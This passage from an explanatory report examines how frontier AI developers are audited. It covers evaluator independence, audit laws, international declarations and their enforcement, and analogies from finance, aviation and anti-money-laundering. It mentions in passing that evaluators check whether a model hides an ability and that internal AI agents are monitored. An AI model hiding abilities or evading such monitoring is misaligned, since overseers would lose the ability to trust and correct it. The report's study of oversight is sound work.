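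Bak-Coleman traced the funding of the AI Evaluator Forum's members and found that some billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Under METR's own policy, the test for a conflict is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman invites readers to apply that test to an environmental group funded by oil investors. In a second article, Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's employment rules overlook recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that under the standard an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

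Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally count as having a conflict of interest. Gyges also objects that METR is understaffed and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

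METR's conduct is some evidence that it does not go easy on Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey in it was small and vaguely worded. Anthropic still gave METR access after this criticism, and by October six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

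But neither the May nor the November review stopped Anthropic from releasing a valuable model. An evaluator's independence is hardest to maintain when its report could cost the company billions, and METR's reviews have not yet tested that in public. Anthropic also volunteered, while a less willing company could quietly decline to renew the arrangement. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address the pressure a company can exert through its control of future access. This seems right, because an evaluator can't write a rule that obliges a company to invite it back.

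Some measures partly protect evaluators' independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company, and names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further partners. Having several evaluators makes it more awkward to drop one for being critical. The Forum's letter on embedding asks for several evaluators, and says they should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture fits the second condition poorly because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A legal duty to admit auditors would be the strongest remedy for their dependence on future access. No such duty covers whole frontier developers yet, but legislators have tried compulsory audits elsewhere.

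### New York's hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on automated tools that screen job applicants. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The central calculation is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 60 of 200 male applicants (30%) and 40 of 200 female applicants (20%), the women's ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67. Under a long-standing federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. New York's law sets no minimum, so the employer can publish 0.67 and keep using the tool, although anti-discrimination law still applies.

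For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or has ignored the law.

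For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed people working under the law and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the companies that sold the tools. The interviewees also disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. A law can therefore require an audit without giving the auditor a right to see the evidence.

The state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, so few complaints are to be expected. The comptroller's staff also made test calls to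 the city's hotline about these tools, and operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

### Large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors a legal right of access, and METR has no comparable right at any AI company. Under the Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and answer their questions. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

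The act also bars a firm from auditing a platform if the firm sold it other services on the same subjects in the previous twelve months. The firm must promise not to sell the platform any such services in the following twelve. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations, or why it won't. The public version of a report may leave out confidential information, but regulators receive the full text and the reasons for each omission.

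If that last rule had applied to AI in November, a public authority would have seen the evidence behind METR's estimate, and Anthropic could still have kept its training methods secret from competitors.

Each platform still chooses its own auditor, and this is the weak point. Large accounting firms did much of the work for the first reports, which came out in late 2024, and they sell many other services to technology companies. The law's duties are also broad. For instance, platforms must take reasonable and effective measures against risks to public debate, and the auditor has to decide what counts as effective. The platform can influence that decision from the start because it supplies the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.

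The effect of the audits is hard to measure. In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles for researchers. The Commission built that case through its own investigation and published preliminary findings on all three problems in July 2024, before the public could read X's first audit. Audits may have led other platforms to fix problems without announcing it, but such fixes are difficult to count.

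New York required audits but provided little access or enforcement, while the EU added both but let companies choose their auditors. The medical device regulators described earlier go further by jointly recognising audit firms and sending staff to watch them work.

### Too few qualified people

AI has few auditors to carry out compulsory audits. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous embedded assessments covering at least three areas: monitoring of internal agents, security controls on those agents, and model alignment. METR used two and a half people for one question at Anthropic. If each area needs that many, the six companies in the White House Accord would need 45 full-time evaluators (2.5 × 3 × 6). This rough guess leaves out chemical and biological risks, information security and every developer outside the accord. Although 45 people is not many for a big accounting firm, it is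 a lot for a field in which the same few organisations keep appearing. METR, for example, is embedded at Anthropic and is also one of OpenAI's assessors.

The shortage also affects independence. People who understand how frontier models are trained often learned this at a frontier company, and many have friends there or own shares in it. A strict ban on such ties would exclude much of the available talent, while a lenient one would raise Bak-Coleman's objection again. Waiting periods, like the twelve months in the EU's act, are a compromise that AI evaluators could adopt now for employment as well as consulting.

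Large professional firms could supply staff for audits quickly, as they did for audits of platforms in Europe. Anthropic's choice of Accenture is an early trial of this approach. These firms know how to examine records and controls, but fewer of their employees could tell whether a model was hiding an ability. Joint teams would help, with accountants checking the logs and specialists checking the model.

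Each new auditor is also another place from which secrets can leak. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks it considers near-misses. In March, thieves stole a key that gave them access to public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation with a few dozen staff now has to protect information that foreign intelligence services would like to have, so companies have a legitimate reason to limit what they share.

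### Evidence that stays in one country

All these limits are tighter when the auditor or the reader is abroad. A Kenyan regulator who wanted to see the unredacted version of METR's report would need Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic might fear that a copy would reach a competitor. American export law could also be an obstacle, because it treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even at a meeting in California. If officials decided that details of a model's training were controlled, Anthropic might need a licence before showing the regulator the report. This worry is more than theoretical, since the US government used export controls on two Anthropic models in June.

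Classified tests, such as the American benchmarks for hacking skills, can't be shared across borders without an agreement between governments. Some countries could extend their existing intelligence-sharing arrangements to AI, which would help Britain and Canada much more than Kenya or Brazil.

Safety institutes have shared more when fewer of them were involved. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with the companies' cooperation, and published reports on both. The wider network of institutes relied largely on openly available models for its joint exercises, so members did not have to decide who could see a company's secrets. No group of governments has yet agreed on who would receive the confidential version of a company audit.

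### American inspectors and Chinese audit firms

Financial regulators spent almost twenty years on a similar problem. When the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, it required every firm that audits a company listed in the United States to accept the board's inspections, wherever the firm is based. Inspectors read the auditor's working papers, the notes, bank confirmations and calculations behind an audit opinion. By 2021 they could do this in more than 50 foreign jurisdictions, but they still could not do it properly in mainland China or Hong Kong.

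The Chinese government objected that working papers might contain state secrets, especially when the audited company was state-owned. Chinese law prohibited firms from giving the papers to foreign regulators without official approval. The two sides signed an agreement in 2013 on sharing documents for individual investigations, but it did not lead to regular inspections. Chinese companies kept raising money in New York, and investors relied on audits that no American inspector had checked.

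Negotiation alone had achieved little before a scandal changed the politics in 2020. Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented sales worth about $300 million. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required American exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The law set a deadline and left regulators little room for leniency.

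The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, twenty months after the act became law. The PCAOB would choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors would see complete, unredacted working papers and could interview the auditors. They could view certain sensitive items, such as personal data, but not keep them. The Chinese regulator described the terms a little differently, saying that inspectors would get documents through it and that its officials would take part in interviews. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have made the agreement easier to reach by removing some of the most sensitive files.

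More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reviewing eight audits by two firms. They found serious deficiencies in all four audits by KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four by PwC Hong Kong. In each of the seven, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, and investors had been trusting these opinions for years. These deficiencies don't prove that the companies' accounts were wrong, and inspectors don't choose audits at random. The PCAOB's chair said such results were not unexpected in places it was inspecting for the first time.

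Some of this could work for AI. The American inspectors examined the auditors' files and did not need to enter the Chinese companies. A foreign regulator could similarly read METR's unredacted evidence in a secure room in California, take no copies, and tell its own government whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Anthropic would reveal its methods to a few named officials instead of the whole industry. Nobody appears to have tried this with a frontier developer. The arrangement would suit officials from Norway or Kenya better than officials from China, where companies compete with Anthropic.

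The pressure is harder to copy. Chinese companies badly wanted access to American investors, and the United States could take it away. Kenya has no comparable leverage over Anthropic. The EU has more, because few developers would willingly give up its market, and a group of smaller countries might gain some by making inspection a condition of their government contracts. The American government could also forbid a company to show its files to foreigners, as the Chinese government did for years. The pressure would then have to reach the government as well as the company.

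## Whether commitments in international declarations can be enforced

The Paris Declaration, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, does not subject signatories that break their commitments to inspections or to penalties such as expulsion from a stock exchange. The declaration can still matter if its wording is clear enough for others to tell when a commitment has been broken, or if someone else, such as a legislature or a large customer, puts pressure on signatories to comply.

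### The Paris Declaration, clause by clause

This table follows the copy on the website of the Government of the Netherlands.

| Subject | Who promises | Key words | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A common framework for evaluation and risk management | Everyone | "committed to establishing" | Which tests, which limits, and when |
| Results in a standard format, and a shared repository | Everyone | "agree to publish" | Who decides which findings are too sensitive |
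| Obeying safety standards, with independent evaluation | Everyone | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | What happens where no standard exists |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" | Whether anyone will change a law |
| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | To whom, and in how much detail |
| Evaluation by qualified outsiders | Developers | "support", with conditions | Almost everything |
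| Ways to shut a model down, even during training | Developers | "commit to implement" | Who tests whether they work |
| People removing a model's safeguards | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | Any action |
| Reports of serious incidents | Everyone | "recognize the value" | Whether a new mechanism "would help" |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" | When the channels will open |

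None of these verbs creates a legal duty, but some make failure easier to notice. In a year, a journalist can ask each of the nine governments where its whistleblower channel is, but it is much harder to show that a government has failed to recognise a need.

The promise of "strict compliance", which looks like the strongest in the text, covers only standards that a competent national authority has set or recognised. A company in a country without such standards therefore complies automatically.

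Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", by qualified evaluators, and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". Suppose an evaluator that has always tested a company's finished models asks to see an unfinished one. The company could refuse without breaking its promise by saying that the request is inappropriate, that the risk is too small, that the evaluator is unqualified, or that it has never allowed this before. The condition about existing practices is the oddest, since a new declaration is presumably meant to change them.

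The signatories stressed the urgency of "tangible and immediate results", according to the Élysée's copy of the declaration, but they set no deadlines, appointed nobody to check progress and agreed no penalties. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, Stanciuc reported.

Several of the most important parties did not sign the Paris Declaration and so made no commitments under it. The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Of the six companies in the White House Accord, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Google, for example, could turn an evaluator away without breaking the declaration.

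### Different laws, competitors and new governments

Companies that make the same promise may have to keep it under different laws. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model and nobody gets hurt. A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice has to tell the EU's AI Office within five days. In California, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and the developer then has 15 days to report it. A developer active in both places would have to report this theft to the EU but not to California. The Paris signatories see value in sharing "timely information" about serious incidents, but haven't agreed on what counts as timely or serious.

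Competition can lead a company to weaken a promise it has already made. Several developers judge the risk of their own models partly by comparing them with competitors' released models. If two companies each reserve the right to relax their safeguards once the other has done so, a single careless release can lower the standard for both. Elections and rivalries with other governments can similarly lead governments to weaken their promises.

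The United States signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024 under President Biden but refused to sign the next summit's statement, in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that American officials disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Britain also refused, complaining that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on national security, but it signed in Paris in November 2026 under a new prime minister. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that China signed at Bletchley, stayed out of the Seoul Declaration and signed the February 2025 statement. China then did not sign in November 2026.

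Governments can also praise a commitment they have not made. The Paris signatories cite the September call for mandatory testing as groundwork for their own declaration, but the host country, France, had not signed that call when Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported on it.

### How companies treated their 2023 promises

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, with outside help, and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported weaknesses, and label AI-generated audio and images. The remaining commitments were to publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI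 to problems such as cancer and climate change.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the original wording, and answered them using only material that the companies had published themselves. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

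The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%.

Companies did well where a promise matched their commercial interests. All 16 had published something about their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested for every risk on the White House's list. Eleven of the 16 got nothing for protecting their model weights. (The study's summary gives an average of 17% for this commitment and its results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the scores of the individual companies.)

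The White House did not appoint anyone to monitor the commitments or tell the public about progress. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies making such promises publish a report six months later on what they did about each one.

### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 made more specific promises. They agreed to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached a threshold. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk back below the threshold. They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, so outsiders could check then whether they had done so.

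Of the twenty companies that had signed by late 2025, eight had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories and the French developer Mistral, which went on to sign the Paris Declaration.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

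The median score was 18%, and no company scored above 34%. A framework combining the best passage on every criterion from all twelve documents would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a good deal just by copying one another. Ten of the twelve described reasonably clearly how they decide whether to release a model, but none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, which makes it hard to say when a company has accepted too much.

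Companies' promises about audits varied widely. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for committing to annual external audits. Anthropic scored 75% for a review about once a year, which would check whether staff had followed procedures but not whether the risks were under control. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10%. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall. This is a conflict of interest, though the researchers disclosed it. Anthropic has revised its framework since the researchers scored it.

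Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | Evidence of keeping the 2023 promises | Strength of safety framework | Signed in Paris in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | 20% | No |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | No |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | No |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | No |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Yes |

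### What scores based on public documents can show

The two rankings are similar, but the studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues gave a point for fairly modest evidence that a company had done something, while Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with practices in industries that have managed deadly risks for decades. OpenAI's scores differ because of these standards, not because the company became less trustworthy between the studies. A headline that a company "scored 33% on safety" would be misleading without naming the standard used.

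Both studies score companies mostly on what they publish. A developer that publishes an excellent testing policy and ignores it would score higher than one that tests every model thoroughly and publishes nothing. Secrecy can also be legitimate, because a detailed public account of how a company protects its weights would help thieves.

The vague wording of many promises adds to the uncertainty. In the White House study, the two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the scores, compared with about half if both had guessed at random. One question was whether a company was "protecting children". Meta got the point for working with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

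The scores also don't show how much the commitments changed what companies did, since companies might have tested their models and published the capabilities anyway. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare the signatories with similar companies that did not sign, and there are very few of those.

Public documents are good evidence of whether a company has kept a promise to publish something. xAI said in its framework that it would share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. In August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, xAI also removed specific capability thresholds from its framework. Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. Outsiders noticed the change only because the draft was public. They would have needed an auditor to find out whether a company had secretly ignored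 a threshold.

### Writing the promises into law

A legislature can make a voluntary promise binding, and several have begun to do so. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Law | Status | Main duty | Largest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the European Commission can impose fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
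| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed; takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Publish a framework and have it audited every year | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
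| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; the state has until January 2029 to open a register of auditors | Rules for auditors | Not comparable |
| US federal bill | Not law | Publish a framework and undergo audits | Not settled |

California's SB 53 legally requires a developer to follow its own framework. The developer can write the framework largely as it likes, but the state's attorney general can seek a fine if the developer breaks it. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The law may also encourage vague commitments, because a company that promises three months of testing can be penalized for stopping after two, while one that promises "appropriate testing" probably can't. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

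The EU goes further by setting requirements for the contents of the framework that developers must give the AI Office if they sign its Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but it still has to comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

American fines are small by the standards of these companies. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. The developer in the earlier invented example earned an extra $2 billion by skipping its tests, so neither fine alone would have changed its decision. The European Commission also has the stronger power to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

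Illinois was the first state to require audits of frontier developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the requirement applies to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own frameworks. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass easily, and Stelling and colleagues' median of 18% suggests that many frameworks are weak.

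The two California laws from September 2026 deal with the quality of auditors. State officials have until January 2028 to write the requirements for recognising "independent verification organizations", according to GovBuddy's *SB 813*. They must also open a register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate system while national and international standards were still developing.

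Lawyers disagree about how serious this fragmentation is. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) regards the laws in California, New York and Illinois as similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models throughout the country. Foreign customers could benefit too, since a company is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for Kenya, for example, but Kenyan officials couldn't enforce the framework.

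A bipartisan federal bill from June 2026 would create a single national system. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the director of CAISI would license the auditors and that large developers would undergo audits twice a year. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the bill would also shield auditors from some lawsuits. This might persuade more firms to enter a field with few qualified people, but it would also give auditors one less reason to be careful.

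Even a well-drafted law can't make up for poor tests, and New York City's experience with hiring algorithms shows that officials also have to look for violations.

### Markets, contracts, insurance and publicity

Regulators can sometimes act faster by threatening a company's access to customers. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had given users more information about their data, a way to object to its use in training, and an age check. Italy had no special AI law at the time, so the regulator used privacy law, and the order put OpenAI's access to millions of potential users at risk.

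A company can also decide not to serve a market. Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold a new model from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. The EU can usually tolerate such decisions, but a country the size of Sierra Leone or Bahrain probably has to act with other countries.

Governments can set conditions on what they buy without passing a law. American agencies have done this with cloud computing since 2011 under the FedRAMP programme, in which accredited outside firms test the security of a service before agencies use it. The nine Paris governments could buy AI only from developers that let independent evaluators examine their models. They would have to go without a popular model if its developer refused, and ministries that already depend on that model would press for an exception.

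Insurers may also demand audits, but for catastrophic risks their influence depends on how much they cover. Suppose a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and a $1 million audit leads to changes that halve this chance. The average annual loss falls from $100 million to $50 million, so an insurer that covered everything could offer a discount of up to $50 million, far more than the cost of the audit. But few insurers could pay out $100 billion. If the policy stops at $1 billion, the insurer's average annual loss falls only from $1 million to $500,000, and the discount would not pay for the audit. Insurance would work better for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from the fraud agent.

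Publicity is the easiest kind of pressure to apply. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first model card for it several weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was fulfilling them. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, and the argument faded. A monitor that published a list of which commitments had been kept or broken could at least have given a ruling.

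### Aviation audits and money-laundering lists

Aviation and banking have international bodies that put pressure on governments but cannot fine them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards under a 1944 treaty. For decades it largely relied on states to report honestly on their own compliance. After a series of accidents, the United States began its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities in 1992, and ICAO made its audits compulsory for all member states in 1999.

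Auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) examine a country's aviation regulator. They read the country's laws, check whether the regulator has enough inspectors, and look at how it licenses pilots and airlines. ICAO publishes each country's results and issues a public warning about any country that has not fixed serious problems in time.

ICAO gave Thailand such a warning in June 2015, mainly because the Thai regulator had not properly checked the airlines it had certified. ICAO could not ground planes, but Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded Thailand's rating that December. The Thai government set up a new regulator and began recertifying its airlines. ICAO removed the warning in October 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025.

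The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, has even less formal power. Its 40 recommendations against money laundering are not a treaty. Experts from other countries visit a country, question its officials and write a report, which the members discuss. If the results are poor and the country does not improve, FATF may put it on a public "grey list" with a plan of action. FATF puts the countries it considers most dangerous on a separate list.

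Banks and investors provide most of the pressure. They check transactions with listed countries more carefully or avoid them. International Monetary Fund economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Governments often respond quickly to this threat. In 2001, FATF gave the Philippines until 30 September to pass a law against money laundering or face countermeasures, and the president signed one on 29 September. South Africa joined the grey list in 2023 and completed all 22 items in its plan before FATF removed it in October 2025.

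FATF also found that countries could pass the right laws and then fail to use them, so since 2013 its reviewers have rated results separately from legislation. Studies of AI companies' safety frameworks still mostly assess what the frameworks say rather than whether companies follow them. It is much easier to show that FATF changed laws than that it reduced money laundering, because nobody knows how much money is laundered.

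| Condition | Aviation | Money laundering | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards | Detailed rules under a treaty | 40 non-binding recommendations | No shared risk limits |
| Access for inspectors | Governments admit them | Governments accept peer review | Mostly up to the developer |
| What a country risks | New air routes | Foreign banking and investment | Very little so far |
| Large powers | The United States also runs its own checks | The G7 founded the body | The United States and China did not sign in Paris |
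| Visibility of failures | Crashes are public | Mostly hidden | Often hidden inside companies |

Anti-money-laundering standards are the closer comparison, because failures are hard to see and the standards are not binding. This suggests that governments could start without a treaty. For example, officials from two Paris signatories could visit a third signatory every two years and report on whether it had set safety standards, opened its whistleblower channel and published its test results. The officials would not need access to any company's models.

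Getting anyone to care about a bad report would be harder. A bank that handles criminal money can face enormous fines at home, so it has a strong reason to avoid countries listed for weak money-laundering controls. A hospital that buys a model from a badly supervised developer usually faces no penalty. Governments could change this by requiring hospitals, banks and power companies to use audited models for important tasks.

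The biggest difference is that two countries host most of the leading AI developers. FATF has put small and middle-sized economies on its grey list, but never a member of the G7. The United States avoided the list in 2016 even though reviewers gave it the lowest possible mark for transparency about who owns companies. A similar list for AI would probably influence countries that mainly buy frontier models but have little effect on the countries that build them, unless the EU and other large markets were willing to restrict American or Chinese products.

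### Whether soft promises lead to hard law

Defenders of declarations accept most of these weaknesses but think critics judge declarations too early. Governments that can't yet agree on a law can agree on a declaration, try it out, and legislate once they know what works. Nuclear safety may be the best precedent. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986. Governments then used the guidelines as a basis for a binding convention on early notification, which opened for signature five months after the accident.

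Safety frameworks also began as voluntary commitments and later became legal obligations in some places. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written theirs before the Seoul summit, and the Seoul commitments spread the idea to other companies. The EU then required frameworks from companies that sign its Code of Practice, California made developers follow the ones they publish, and Illinois added a requirement for an auditor. This took less than three years, from Anthropic's first framework in September 2023 to the Illinois law in July 2026.

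The declarations were only partly responsible for these laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of the summits. American states passed the other laws without having signed any of the declarations, and California's legislature had already passed a broader safety bill in 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. But legislators could point to documents that leading companies had already written, which made it difficult for those companies to call the requirement impractical.

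Voluntary commitments can also take the place of law. The companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Congress has still not passed any, and in September 2026 the next administration asked for another set of voluntary commitments.

Chernobyl suggests that governments may not use a draft until an accident creates the political will. When Newsom signed SB 813, its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, referred to dangers from AI agents that had come to light that week, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. If a serious accident changes ministers' minds, the Paris text will give them little to copy on incident reporting, because the signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help. Before then, the nine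 governments could settle which incidents count, who must report them and how quickly.
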